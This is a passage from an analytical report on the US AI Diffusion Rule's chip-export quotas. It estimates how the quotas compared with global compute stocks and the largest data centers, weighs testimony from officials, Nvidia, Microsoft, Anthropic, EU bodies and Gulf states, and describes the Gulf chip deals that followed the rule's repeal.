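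The risk of theft explains part of the headquarters test. A company that holds weights lawfully can pass them on, and its government may pressure it to do so. But BIS would already have checked a validated Polish company for Chinese influence and required it to meet the same security standards as an American one. A German company could have kept covered weights in Warsaw under the license exception, while the Polish company would have faced a presumption of denial in the same city. As with chips, BIS published no standard that the Polish company could meet to receive the same treatment.

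## Estimates of the distribution the quotas would have produced

The effect of the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas depends on how many chips existed and where people wanted to put them, so every estimate compares a limit in the rule with a guess about supply or demand. Analysts made such estimates in early 2025, and better data have appeared since.

### Where the computing power was

The United States had most of the world's AI computing power before the rule. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI chip clusters, estimates the US share of their total performance at about 70 percent at the start of 2019 and 75 percent in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20 percent to 40 percent in early 2022, then fell to 15 percent. That rise may only reflect gaps in the study's data, which cover 10 to 20 percent of world capacity. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI computing,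 found almost the same shares for May 2025.

Epoch AI has since used customs and production records to estimate where chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States by October 2026 and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. The remaining 18 percent or so went to all other countries, including Britain, Japan and the rest of the first tier. The lower figure for China does not mean its share fell after May 2025, because the two methods count different things.

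A chip's location does not determine who owns or can use it. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier models. Their figure may be higher than the 82 percent located in the United States and China partly because American companies own many chips in other countries.

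### The size of one quota

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined the quota as a "permitted cumulative installed base" for 2025 to 2027, so a country that licensed 49,900 H100s in 2025 would have had none left for the next two years. Some writers overstate the quota by treating it as annual. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025), for example, says that second-tier countries could import 50,000 advanced GPUs per year. The mistake is easy to make because the small-order exception did reset every January. Rhodium Group and CSIS both describe the quota correctly.

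BIS set the quota in TPP, so it would have covered fewer of the newer chips. The table uses chip counts that CSIS calculated from SemiAnalysis data.

| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips in one quota |
|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | 15,800 | 49,900 |
| B200 | 35,900 | 22,000 |
| GB300 | 59,900 | 13,200 |
| Assumed 2027 chip | 124,000 | 6,400 |

For the last row, CSIS assumed that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured a faster rate for Nvidia's data center chips, one doubling every 1.43 years. At that rate, the quota would cover only about 5,000 chips in 2027.

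CSIS concludes that the quota would have become more restrictive over time. This is true only relative to other countries, since the quota would have allowed the same total processing performance (TPP) whether a country bought 49,900 H100s or 13,200 GB300s. A country that filled its quota would have kept the same computing power while unrestricted countries added more every year.

A single cloud company could also easily have used up a quota with a cluster of 13,000 GB300s, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to the SemiAnalysis study *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025).

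### One quota and the largest clusters

Epoch AI estimates that the most computing power in any one AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A country's three-year quota would have been a shrinking fraction of that amount.

| Date | Largest data center | H100 equivalents | One quota as a share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 25% |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 17% |
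| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7% |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 5% |

CSIS wrote that 100,000 H100s would be three times the capacity of Colossus in 2024, which made the second-tier limits look more generous than they were. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows that Colossus had already reached 100,000 H100 equivalents by September 2024. By November 2026, it described Colossus 2 as the world's largest data center.

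One quota of 49,900 H100s could still have supported a large training run. Patel and colleagues say that an H100 runs more than 25 percent below its advertised speed even in ideal tests. At an assumed 40 percent of the advertised speed, the chips would perform 10^26 operations, the rule's minimum for a controlled model, in about 59 days.

CSIS expected second-tier countries to lack the computing power for such models and have to rent it. That may be right for most of them, but the quota would not have been the reason if one company could obtain nearly all of a country's quota. It would have been a much greater obstacle to matching the leading developers of 2026, whose largest sites had more than ten times as many H100 equivalents as the quota allowed.

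BIS said it aimed to keep the larger limits for national validated end users about a year behind the frontier. The limit for the last quarter of 2025 was 100,000 H100s, about the size of the largest site a year earlier. But the limit for the last quarter of 2026 was 270,000, while the largest site already had 470,000 at the end of 2025.

The gap would have kept growing. The limit for all of 2027 was 320,000, and a Microsoft site in Atlanta passed it in October 2025. By the end of 2027, an approved foreign company would have been more than two years behind unless BIS had raised the limit at one of its planned annual reviews. Officials evidently expected the largest clusters to grow more slowly than they did, so the limits would have produced a larger gap than officials said they wanted.

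### An American company with one million H100s

An American cloud company with universal validated status would have faced percentage limits instead. The table compares one country's quota with those limits for a company that owns one million H100 equivalents worldwide.

| Location | Limit | H100 equivalents | Compared with one quota |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| United States | At least 50% | 500,000 | 10 times |
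| All second-tier countries | At most 25% | 250,000 | 5 times |
| Any one second-tier country | At most 7% | 70,000 | 1.4 times |

If the company kept only the minimum at home, it could put 500,000 chips abroad. It could put all of them in allied first-tier countries, or use its whole second-tier allowance of 250,000 and put the rest in first-tier countries. It could install more chips in Malaysia than Malaysia's entire quota, and none of them would count against that quota.

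Patel and colleagues' model of individual data centers led them to expect that all the major American cloud companies would stay well within the 50 and 25 percent limits for the next few years.

The 7 percent limit was tighter for companies that had concentrated their investment in one country. Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's plans for Malaysia would bring it up to the limit and that Oracle's would put it far over. According to CSIS, Oracle planned to invest $6.5 billion there. If half of that paid for H100s at $25,000 each, the price implied by CSIS's cost estimate for a full quota, Oracle would have had 130,000 in Malaysia. To stay within 7 percent, it would have needed about 1.9 million worldwide.

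The percentages allow much larger numbers when applied to the whole industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. If the five largest American owners held 71 percent of that, they had about 12.1 million. With universal status, the five could have placed 3 million in the second tier, including up to 850,000 in one country, or 17 times its quota. Heim likewise describes the rule as positioning first-tier computing providers to lead. A great deal of hardware could have spread under American ownership, but local companies would have been renting it.

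### All the quotas together

The quotas look small beside the largest clusters, but about 150 countries had one. The United Nations has 193 members. Subtracting the 18 that were in the first tier (Taiwan is not a member) and the 23 under a US arms embargo leaves 152. Their quotas add up to

152 × 790 million = 120 billion TPP,

or about 7.6 million H100 equivalents. If every government had negotiated a doubled quota, the total would have been 15.2 million.

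Converting electrical power into chips makes this easier to compare with demand. Epoch AI put the power use of Colossus at 280 megawatts. With 200,000 H100 equivalents, that is about 1.4 kilowatts each, so one gigawatt supports roughly 714,000. Patel and colleagues expected AI chips to account for more than 5 gigawatts of data center capacity in the second tier by 2027. At the same ratio, 5 gigawatts would support about 3.6 million H100 equivalents. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the table also shows the result if they do twice as much.

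| Compared with | H100 equivalents (millions) | Sum of quotas as a share |
|---|---:|---:|
| World stock a year before Stanford's figure | 5.2 | 146% |
| World stock in Stanford's report | 17.1 | 44% |
| Stock outside the United States and China | 3.1 | 246% |
| Expected second-tier demand by 2027, Colossus ratio | 3.6 | 212% |
| The same demand with twice the computing per watt | 7.1 | 106% |
| Chips added worldwide from 2025 to 2027 | 116 | 7% |

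Several of these figures are rough. The first row is Stanford HAI's total divided by its estimated annual growth factor of 3.3. The third applies Epoch's 18 percent, which includes the first-tier allies, to Stanford's total. The last assumes that Stanford's figure is for the end of 2025 and that additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives for the computing power of chips sold since 2024. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world stock in May 2026 at around 20 million, which suggests that 116 million may be too high.

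When BIS issued the rule, the quotas therefore probably added up to more computing power than the world had. They also exceeded the demand SemiAnalysis expected from second-tier countries by 2027, though only slightly if newer chips are much more efficient. If the US government's main aim had been to minimize the number of chips outside allied countries, it probably would not have offered 50,000 H100s to each of 152 countries.

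But countries could not trade their quotas, so Malaysia could not have used any quota that Bhutan left unused. If ten countries had accounted for all 3.6 million chips of expected demand, their quotas would have covered only 499,000, or 14 percent. The other 86 percent would have needed small orders, doubled quotas or owners with validated status. The quotas would therefore have done little to limit the total number of chips in the second tier, but they would have strongly limited large clusters in a few countries unless the United States had approved the clusters' owners or negotiated with the countries' governments.

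That could have changed if more countries had wanted large clusters. Epoch reports that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped enough of the chips it makes for Google to equal about 2 million H100s, which would fill 40 quotas. With supply growing that fast, a quota that seemed ample for a medium-sized country in early 2025 might have been too small by 2027.

### The countries with the largest plans

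CSIS used SemiAnalysis data to identify where the quotas would have been too small. Only four second-tier countries had plans for more than one gigawatt of AI data centers, compared with nine of the 18 foreign destinations in the first tier. At the Colossus ratio, one gigawatt could power the chips in about 14 quotas. The next table converts some of the plans CSIS lists into H100 equivalents.

| Plan | Gigawatts | H100 equivalents | Number of quotas |
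|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malaysia, capacity designed for advanced Nvidia chips by 2027 | 1.75 | 1.25 million | 25 |
| India, all planned data centers | 3 | 2.1 million | 43 |
| "AI City" in Brazil | 4.75 | 3.4 million | 68 |
| G42 and Khazna in the UAE, near-term sites | 0.41 | 290,000 | 6 |

These plans are weaker evidence than actual orders. The developers of the Brazilian project had land next to a large electrical substation but still needed funding for a campus that CSIS estimated would cost more than $90 billion. Some of India's planned capacity was probably for ordinary cloud services. American companies were to use much of it, and they would not have needed the country's quota.

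CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. The country had 100 megawatts of data centers in 2023 and plans for 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, of which ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts. A limit on Malaysia could therefore have been a way to keep computing power from a Chinese company as well as from Malaysian ones, and the size of the effect does not show which purpose officials had in mind.

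Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought total chip shipments might not fall much, because companies could build more in first-tier countries, bring projects back to the United States, or let American cloud companies take over sites abroad. CSIS expected Australia, with about 3 gigawatts planned, to attract projects that Southeast Asia lost. If these forecasts were right, the rule would have had more effect on who owned the chips and where they were located than on how many Nvidia sold. CSIS relied on SemiAnalysis for its capacity figures, so the two forecasts are not independent.

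The quotas might also have curbed smuggling less than their size suggests. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers moved 660,000 H100 equivalents to China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. About 390 buyers could have obtained that many H100s in one year through the small-order exception. Patel and colleagues warned that smugglers already used small purchases and networks of shell companies, though the new certificates would have left a better paper trail.

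### Data centers built without the quotas

Data centers that companies built or planned after BIS dropped the rule give a better idea of demand than the forecasts from January 2025. Epoch estimates that the DayOne Nusajaya site in Malaysia grew from 34,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 to 280,000 in January 2026. The increase alone was almost five times Malaysia's quota. If one approved national company had owned all the chips, it would also have far exceeded its limit of 120,000 for that quarter.

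Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000 H100 equivalents by April 2026. To have that many there under the 7 percent limit, Oracle would have needed at least 1.2 million worldwide. The British company Nscale had 32,000 in Sines, Portugal, that month, which would have fit within the Portuguese quota. Epoch projects 470,000 there by September 2027, more than even a national validated end user could have had.

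These sites show that the limits would have affected real projects, but not what would have happened under the rule. The owners might have split the chips among several approved companies, built in Australia, or persuaded BIS to raise the limits. Epoch's data center records also cover only an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, so the second tier may have other large sites.

The biggest unknown is how many foreign companies BIS would have approved. Ten national validated end users could together have had 3.2 million H100s by 2027, close to the second tier's total expected demand at the Colossus ratio. With no approvals, second-tier companies would have had to share their countries' quotas, place small orders or rent from companies based in the first tier. The regulation allowed either outcome, and BIS dropped the rule before approval decisions could show which was more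 likely.

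## Testimony from officials, companies and foreign governments

The strictness of the limits would have depended on how many foreign data center owners BIS approved, but BIS dropped the rule before that became clear. The officials who made the rule have since described how they expected it to work, and companies and foreign governments have given their own accounts of its purpose. Nearly all of them had money or a reputation at stake. Their testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interest, or when supporters and opponents describe the rule in the same way.

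### The officials who made the rule

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan briefed reporters by phone on 12 January 2025, the day before BIS announced the rule. Raimondo said the goal was "to build a trusted technology ecosystem around the world", according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025). She also said she fully expected that the next administration might change the rule after hearing from companies and partner countries. The limits for each country may therefore have been closer to an opening position than a settled judgment.

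Sullivan wanted to do more than keep technology from China. He wanted to make sure that the capacity to train the most advanced AI "does not get offshored like chips and batteries", according to a press report reproduced in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's *Biden Administration Adopts Rules* (2025). Advanced chipmaking had moved mostly to Taiwan and South Korea, and battery production to China. The United States had thus lost these industries to friends as well as to a rival, so Sullivan's comparison supports the concentration reading.

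A senior official made a more urgent case about China, telling reporters on a call that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that "every minute counts" (Axios, 2025). The official warned that if the next administration froze the controls, China would stockpile American hardware and try to set up remote computing sites in third countries. The official wanted the incoming administration to keep the rule and so had good reason to make the danger sound immediate. BIS itself had given exporters 120 days to comply, which left time for stockpiling.

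Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, discussed it the next day at an event transcribed in CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*. "Normal business can go on", he said, because buyers almost anywhere could get large numbers of chips through licenses, validated status, American companies or agreements between governments. He added that only a few companies build at the largest scale around the world "anyway". An official who saw the market this way might have considered limits on other large owners a small sacrifice.

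Estevez also said BIS had issued so many rules in the administration's last weeks because a new team can lose months learning how to get a rule out, and he didn't want to leave national security matters unfinished. He pointed out that his successors would have 120 days to adjust the diffusion rule.

Estevez was more critical in a 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", which he did not name, but thought it "laid out a good methodology". He said the main purpose was "not to decrease the volume of chips" but to make large buyers adopt cybersecurity, physical security and controls on remote access. According to Estevez, a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with Washington could get "more chips than anyone really would need" in a short period.

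The permitted volumes were large. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the US government's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory runs advanced nuclear simulations on 44,000 recent AMD chips, while one approved foreign company could have had the equivalent of 320,000 H100s by 2027. But the data center in Sines, Portugal, is on course to exceed even that limit, so Estevez was wrong that nobody would need more.

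His admission that he disliked parts of the rule is believable because it doesn't make his own record look better. It also supports the idea that the rule was a compromise, since the head of the agency that issued it did not want everything in it. Sullivan told reporters that agencies met repeatedly over eight months to write the rule, according to Export Compliance Daily.

Estevez's views on enforcement fit the security reading better on remote access than on smuggling. He called smuggling "a little drip here, a little drip there", although Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling to China suggests much more than that. Remote access worried him more. He said that in the Middle East he was not really concerned about chips being diverted, but about Chinese customers using them over the internet. The rule's security conditions addressed that risk by requiring data center owners to check their customers.

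His description of BIS's resources gives some support to CSIS's view that the quotas made up for weak policing. He said the agency had about 175 enforcement officers and a budget that, apart from one new program, had been essentially flat since 2010. However, he was speaking about export enforcement in general, not explaining the quotas.

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, had worked on chip controls at the White House since 2021. He defended the Diffusion Rule at a Johns Hopkins University event in April 2025, saying that because computing power was fundamental and the United States and its allies had such an advantage in it, "we should be careful where we send this" (Combs 2025, *'Nvidia has done just fine'*). This is an argument for protecting an advantage over everyone outside the alliance, and it would apply even to a country that never passed a chip to China.

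Yet Buchanan wanted American AI to spread abroad. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he divided the competition with China into three parts: making the best models, spreading them around the world, and using them for national security. He included "to win over developing nations" in the second part. He also called his own view of the China controls "always maximalist" and said Sullivan had to balance concerns that he himself did not.

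Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, gave a similar account of how Washington should treat countries that are not its adversaries. He said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that he wanted the largest possible trusted ecosystem "where U.S. AI and U.S. technologies are prevalent and even dominant", partly because allies need compatible systems to cooperate on intelligence. By then he headed national security policy at Anthropic, and Buchanan has disclosed advising the company, so their later statements and Anthropic's are not fully independent of one another.

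In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, Sullivan later described the administration's chip controls in general as selective measures against China and other competitors and "not a broad-based technology denial regime". He said the United States was not trying to deprive "any other country" of commercial technology. His description fits the 2022 restrictions much better than it fits a worldwide rule that included a quota for Switzerland.

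### How officials chose countries and what they wanted from the rest

None of these accounts explains why BIS put Spain in the first tier and Portugal in the second. Outside analysts have tried to infer BIS's criteria from the list of first-tier countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the list includes the other four members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership: Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. On a Lawfare podcast, the analyst Janet Egan described the first tier as close allies, such as the Five Eyes, Japan and "a lot of NATO", and countries that met American criteria for export controls.

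Five Eyes membership explains only four of the 18 places, and most NATO members were left out. If countries such as Portugal were excluded because of weak export controls, officials may have avoided saying so because few governments want to tell an ally publicly that its customs service is weak.

The regulation left unclear what second-tier governments had to offer, and Estevez's account helps clarify this. He described the route to national validated status as "a country with an agreement with the U.S., and then a vetted company", which suggests he expected an agreement between governments to come first. This supports the bargaining reading, although the terms he cared about all concerned security.

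### Nvidia, Oracle and the chip industry

Nvidia attacked the rule before it came out. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review" and accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". The company also called it "sweeping overreach", according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies* (2025).

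Raimondo said her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers, and Sullivan said officials had considered companies' views throughout. Both sides could be telling the truth, because officials can ask companies for advice without showing them a draft.

Nvidia had a commercial interest in the rule because its quotas would have limited how many chips some customers could buy. Buchanan replied that Nvidia had "done just fine" because of the "extraordinary demand for AI chips", and he pointed to its share price. But BIS had not begun to enforce the quotas when he said this, so the share price could not show their effect. His point about demand was stronger. While chips were scarce, Nvidia could have sold US customers many of the chips that Malaysia could not buy. Its losses would have grown once supply caught up with demand.

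A source at Nvidia told *The National* that the rules would make it harder for countries such as the UAE to build computing capacity, even for uses much less demanding than frontier AI. Officials had said they were concerned with the largest clusters and the most advanced models. Nvidia had a reason to stress ordinary uses, since doing so made the limits look pointless. Even so, a country with many ordinary users could have filled its quota without training a leading model.

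Finkle's charge that officials were rigging the market fits the commerce reading, but he did not show that they intended to. Nvidia and Oracle both opposed the rule, which counts against a simple form of that reading. Oracle had a more specific interest than Nvidia because its plans for Malaysia far exceeded the 7 percent limit.

The wider industry took Nvidia's side. In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to "rethink" the "flawed" rule, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The association argued that such complicated and far-reaching controls would make American chip companies less competitive in the long term.

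### Microsoft's case for security rules without quotas

In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025), Microsoft president Brad Smith praised the rule's requirement for certified, secure data centers and its measures against diversion to China. He asked for more resources for the Commerce Department to enforce them. But he wanted the new administration to eliminate the "quantitative caps" and stop placing friendly countries in a second tier.

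Smith's proposal is close to a rule based only on security. He thought the actual rule "goes beyond what's needed", so he was in effect arguing that security could not explain all of it.

The proposal would also have suited Microsoft well, so the company's support for security standards is less of a sacrifice than it might seem. It already had the staff and money to meet strict standards, which would have been a heavier burden for a small cloud company in Warsaw or Jakarta. Without the limits, Microsoft could also have grown as fast as it liked.

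Smith said that customers in second-tier countries were losing confidence that they would be able to buy enough computing from Microsoft. His main example was Poland, where he had just announced a $700 million expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk. The rule would probably not have stopped that project. If Microsoft had spent all the money on H100s at $25,000 each, it would have bought 28,000, well within Poland's quota of 49,900. As a universal validated end user, Microsoft could have installed that many under the 7 percent limit if it owned at least 400,000 worldwide. Smith's list of friendly second-tier countries did not include Malaysia, where Microsoft's plans would have reached the limit.

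Smith addressed an administration that cared about exports, so he mentioned the trade deficit and the workers in Indiana who make generators for Microsoft's Polish data centers. He warned that the rule would become "a gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" because customers in second-tier countries would turn to Chinese suppliers, as many countries had done for 5G networks.

In early 2025, customers had few alternatives to American AI chips. At the CSIS event, host Gregory Allen said that Huawei's preferred chipmaker was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers a month and that only 20 percent of the chips were usable. He concluded that the alternative to American AI chips was "no AI chips", and Estevez agreed. But Smith worried about what would happen "over time", and Estevez has also said that export controls lose their purpose once China can make something as good. Smith and Estevez disagreed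 mainly about how long the United States could limit sales before customers had a real choice.

### Anthropic's case for keeping AI infrastructure in America

Anthropic was among the rule's strongest corporate supporters. The company asked BIS to preserve and strengthen the rule in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as early as late 2026 or 2027. It argued that the first country to develop such AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the United States had to keep "control over the global distribution of AI infrastructure".

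Much of Anthropic's comment concerns China and smuggling, but one section discusses "offshoring" and cites chips and batteries, as Sullivan did, along with solar panels. Anthropic argued that in the near term there were not enough AI chips or power grid components to build the necessary data centers both in the United States and abroad. It warned that without controls, foreign subsidies and cheaper energy would draw data centers overseas, and that Americans might depend on foreign ones within three to five years. The company wrote that the rule's limits were designed so that "the AI infrastructure buildout takes place in America and by American firms".

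By this argument, even a perfectly secure data center in a friendly country is a loss, because its chips and electrical transformers could have gone to Virginia. This is the concentration reading with an added preference for American companies. Anthropic did not write the rule and may have read its own wishes into it. But its explanation matches Sullivan's remarks, and unlike fear of smuggling, it explains why American companies must keep half of their computing power at home.

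Anthropic also had a commercial interest. It needs enormous amounts of computing power and does not sell chips, and in its comment it described the supply available to American AI developers as constrained. Limits on foreign buyers would have left more chips for companies like Anthropic and made it harder for foreign rivals to catch up. Its executives had also argued for strict controls on China for other reasons, so the company's commercial interest does not show that it was insincere.

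Some of its evidence on smuggling was weak. It described a scheme that sent 53,000 banned chips worth $12 million to China, or about $226 per chip. In the same comment, it valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million, or more than $23,000 each, so the smuggled chips cannot have been anything like H100s. The processors it described being hidden in a fake pregnancy bump were Intel desktop models. A Singapore fraud case involving servers worth $390 million was much more relevant.

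Anthropic wanted parts of the rule changed. It asked that second-tier countries with strong data center security and export controls be able to "move tiers", for which BIS had published no procedure. It also proposed that any country at high risk of smuggling sign an agreement before hosting more than 50,000 chips from American companies. The country would have to align its export controls with US controls, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military.

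Anthropic wanted the quotas and asked BIS to make one part of the rule stricter. It proposed lowering the limit for orders without a license, which was 1,700 H100s, because smugglers could use it. Microsoft wanted to abolish the quotas, but both companies saw a problem in a fixed second tier and believed that a country should be able to earn better access through security measures.

### The public comments

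The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) recorded 67 comments in docket BIS-2025-0001. Because people chose whether to comment, the number for or against the rule would not measure public opinion. The comments also came after the bureau had written the rule, so they are evidence of how interested groups understood it, but only indirect evidence of why officials adopted it.

Some commenters wanted to keep the rule's main idea in a simpler form. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wrote in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that the United States should "steer the global distribution of American compute" to preserve its lead. It wanted strict import limits for countries that failed to uphold American export controls, "including allies". Access would then have depended on a country's conduct, so Poland could have escaped a limit by improving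 enforcement, and a first-tier country that was lax about enforcement could have received one.

A scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the spread of American models contributes to American success because developers learn from how people around the world use their products. Limiting that spread, on this view, would leave developers with less data for research. The argument applies only partly to the rule, because BIS left companies free to serve foreign users over the internet. It is a stronger objection to the rule's presumption of denial for foreign companies that wanted to hold a model's weights.

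The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Its *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) discussed how export controls could affect a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. Such a group might find it useful to limit the number of places that can train advanced models, even if all of them are friendly to the United States. MIRI announced its response on 14 May, a day after BIS said it would drop the rule.

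### Allies outside the first tier

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. Its *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that selling the EU advanced chips without limits was in America's own interest, and called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The two commissioners had already raised their concerns with the Biden administration, so American officials knew that the rule would upset close partners and issued it anyway. The country list is therefore stronger evidence of American intentions than a promise that would have upset no one.

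Members of the European Parliament complained that the rule threatened the single market, in which goods and services are meant to move freely between EU countries. The rule put 17 EU countries in the second tier, according to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025). A German company that bought H100s under the first-tier exception would have had to promise not to pass them to a Polish company without American permission. The US government would thus have controlled trade in these chips between two EU countries. This did conflict with the single market, though the Commission had an institutional reason to emphasize it, because protecting the single market is one of its main jobs.

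Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) reported that EU authorities and AI researchers feared the controls could derail the training of models on European supercomputers. Sullivan had said that one purpose of the rule was to keep such training in the United States and a few allied countries. The European fears were therefore close to his stated aim, though those allies included several large EU countries.

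The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) expected the rule to harm the Polish government's plan for digital technology through 2035. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, it warned that second-tier countries might have to import the most advanced models. This was much of what American officials intended, since they wanted the world to use American AI. The institute saw it as a loss because Poland would depend on others for a technology it hoped to develop.

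Muzikarova (2025) went further in a commentary on Central and Eastern Europe, arguing that countries that could not rely on America might look to China. Excluded governments and their supporters had a strong incentive to make this threat, because it was the most likely to worry Washington. But it was not very practical while China could barely make enough advanced chips for itself.

The Gulf states had more to bargain with because they had money and energy for data centers far larger than an ordinary quota would allow. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that many second-tier governments "were furious", particularly Gulf powers with close economic and military ties to the United States. UAE officials discussed the policy at the White House in March 2025, two months before BIS dropped it.

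Foreign governments' complaints are better evidence of what they expected to lose than of why Washington imposed the limits. They do count somewhat against the view that the United States mainly wanted concessions, since it would then have helped to tell each government what to offer. More than a month after the announcement, Smith found Polish leaders still asking why their country was in the second tier.

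### David Sacks and the new administration

On 13 May 2025 David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI and cryptocurrency policy, told an investment forum in Riyadh that the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion or proliferation of American technology all over the world". He argued that the United States could manage security risks without blocking the spread of its chips, Reuters reported.

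Sacks was speaking to Saudi investors at the start of President Trump's Gulf tour, so he had a strong reason to make the old policy sound harsh and the new one generous. His description is only partly right, because the rule restricted large purchases much more than small orders or online use of American models. The older license requirement for Saudi buyers would also remain after the quotas ended.

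He had no part in writing the rule, so his remarks are evidence of what the new administration disliked about it. But they are not fully independent of the companies' complaints. Kharon, a risk analysis firm, noted that BIS "aligned with industry criticisms" in announcing the repeal. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump in February with the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, present.

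Sacks objected to limits on the spread of American technology, and Smith objected to quotas for the same reason. Chhabra had helped the previous administration restrict chip exports, but he also wanted American technology to dominate in as many countries as possible. All three believed the United States gains when other countries build on its chips and models. They disagreed about whether it should also limit how much computing power those countries could have. Of the witnesses, Sullivan and Anthropic argued most openly that large-scale AI infrastructure should stay close to home.

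## Licenses and deals after May 2025: the Gulf, China and the AI export program

David Sacks told investors in Riyadh that the United States could manage the risks of AI exports without blocking the spread of its chips. Over the next 18 months, the Trump administration had to decide, without country quotas, who could buy chips and what to ask for in return.

Most second-tier countries needed no deal. BIS enforced the license requirement for advanced chips only where its 2023 rule had applied. It restated this policy in July 2026 in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration* (2026). A Polish company, for example, could again buy any number of H100s without a US license. It relied on BIS's guidance, because the regulations still contained the worldwide license requirement at that time.

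The Gulf states and China still needed licenses, so the terms they got are the best evidence of what the new administration wanted from buyers it did not fully trust.

### The Gulf agreements of May 2025

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the week that BIS announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi, the American and Emirati governments announced plans for a 5-gigawatt campus for AI data centers. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American companies. According to press reports on a draft agreement, the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year from 2025 until at least 2027. G42 would get a fifth, and American companies with data centers in the country would get the rest.

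The UAE promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE.

This matching promise resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies with universal validated status keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. Both tie growth abroad to at least equal growth in the United States. The main difference is that an Emirati investor now helps to finance the American half. Fear of smuggling doesn't explain either arrangement, because building a data center in Texas does not make one in Abu Dhabi more secure.

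Saudi Arabia launched a state-owned AI company, Humain, just before Trump arrived. Nvidia announced that Humain would buy several hundred thousand of its chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

The table compares the Gulf figures with each country's 2025 to 2027 quota under the Diffusion Rule, which would have been 49,900 H100s or about 13,200 GB300s. The reports did not specify the type of chip for the UAE, so the lower figures are based on H100s and the higher ones on GB300s.

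| Plan or license | Chips | H100 equivalents | Number of quotas |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UAE campus at 5 gigawatts, Colossus ratio | – | 3.6 million | 72 |
| Reported UAE imports, 2025 to 2027 | 1.5 million | 1.5 to 5.7 million | 30 to 114 |
| G42's fifth of those imports | 300,000 | 300,000 to 1.1 million | 6 to 23 |
| Humain's first planned purchase | 18,000 | 68,000 | 1.4 |
| November 2025 license for G42 | 35,000 | 133,000 | 2.7 |
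| November 2025 license for Humain | 35,000 | 133,000 | 2.7 |

The American companies' share breaks most sharply with the old rule. That share, four-fifths of the reported imports, would be 1.2 million chips. Even if every chip were an H100, the 7 percent limit would have let American companies put that many in the UAE only if they owned at least 17 million worldwide. That is about as much AI computing power as Stanford HAI found worldwide.

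Jake Sullivan had wanted to keep frontier training in the United States and close allies. Trump's officials worried less about where the chips were but still cared who owned them. They were willing to accept a campus in Abu Dhabi with more than three times the computing power of the largest data center of 2026, on the condition that American companies got most of the chips.

### What Commerce licensed in the Gulf

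The licenses covered far fewer chips than the announcements did. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in November 2025 that the company had received licenses in September to ship the equivalent of 60,400 A100s to the UAE. The A100 is the H100's predecessor and has less than a third of its TPP, so the licenses covered about 19,000 H100 equivalents, or 38 percent of one quota.

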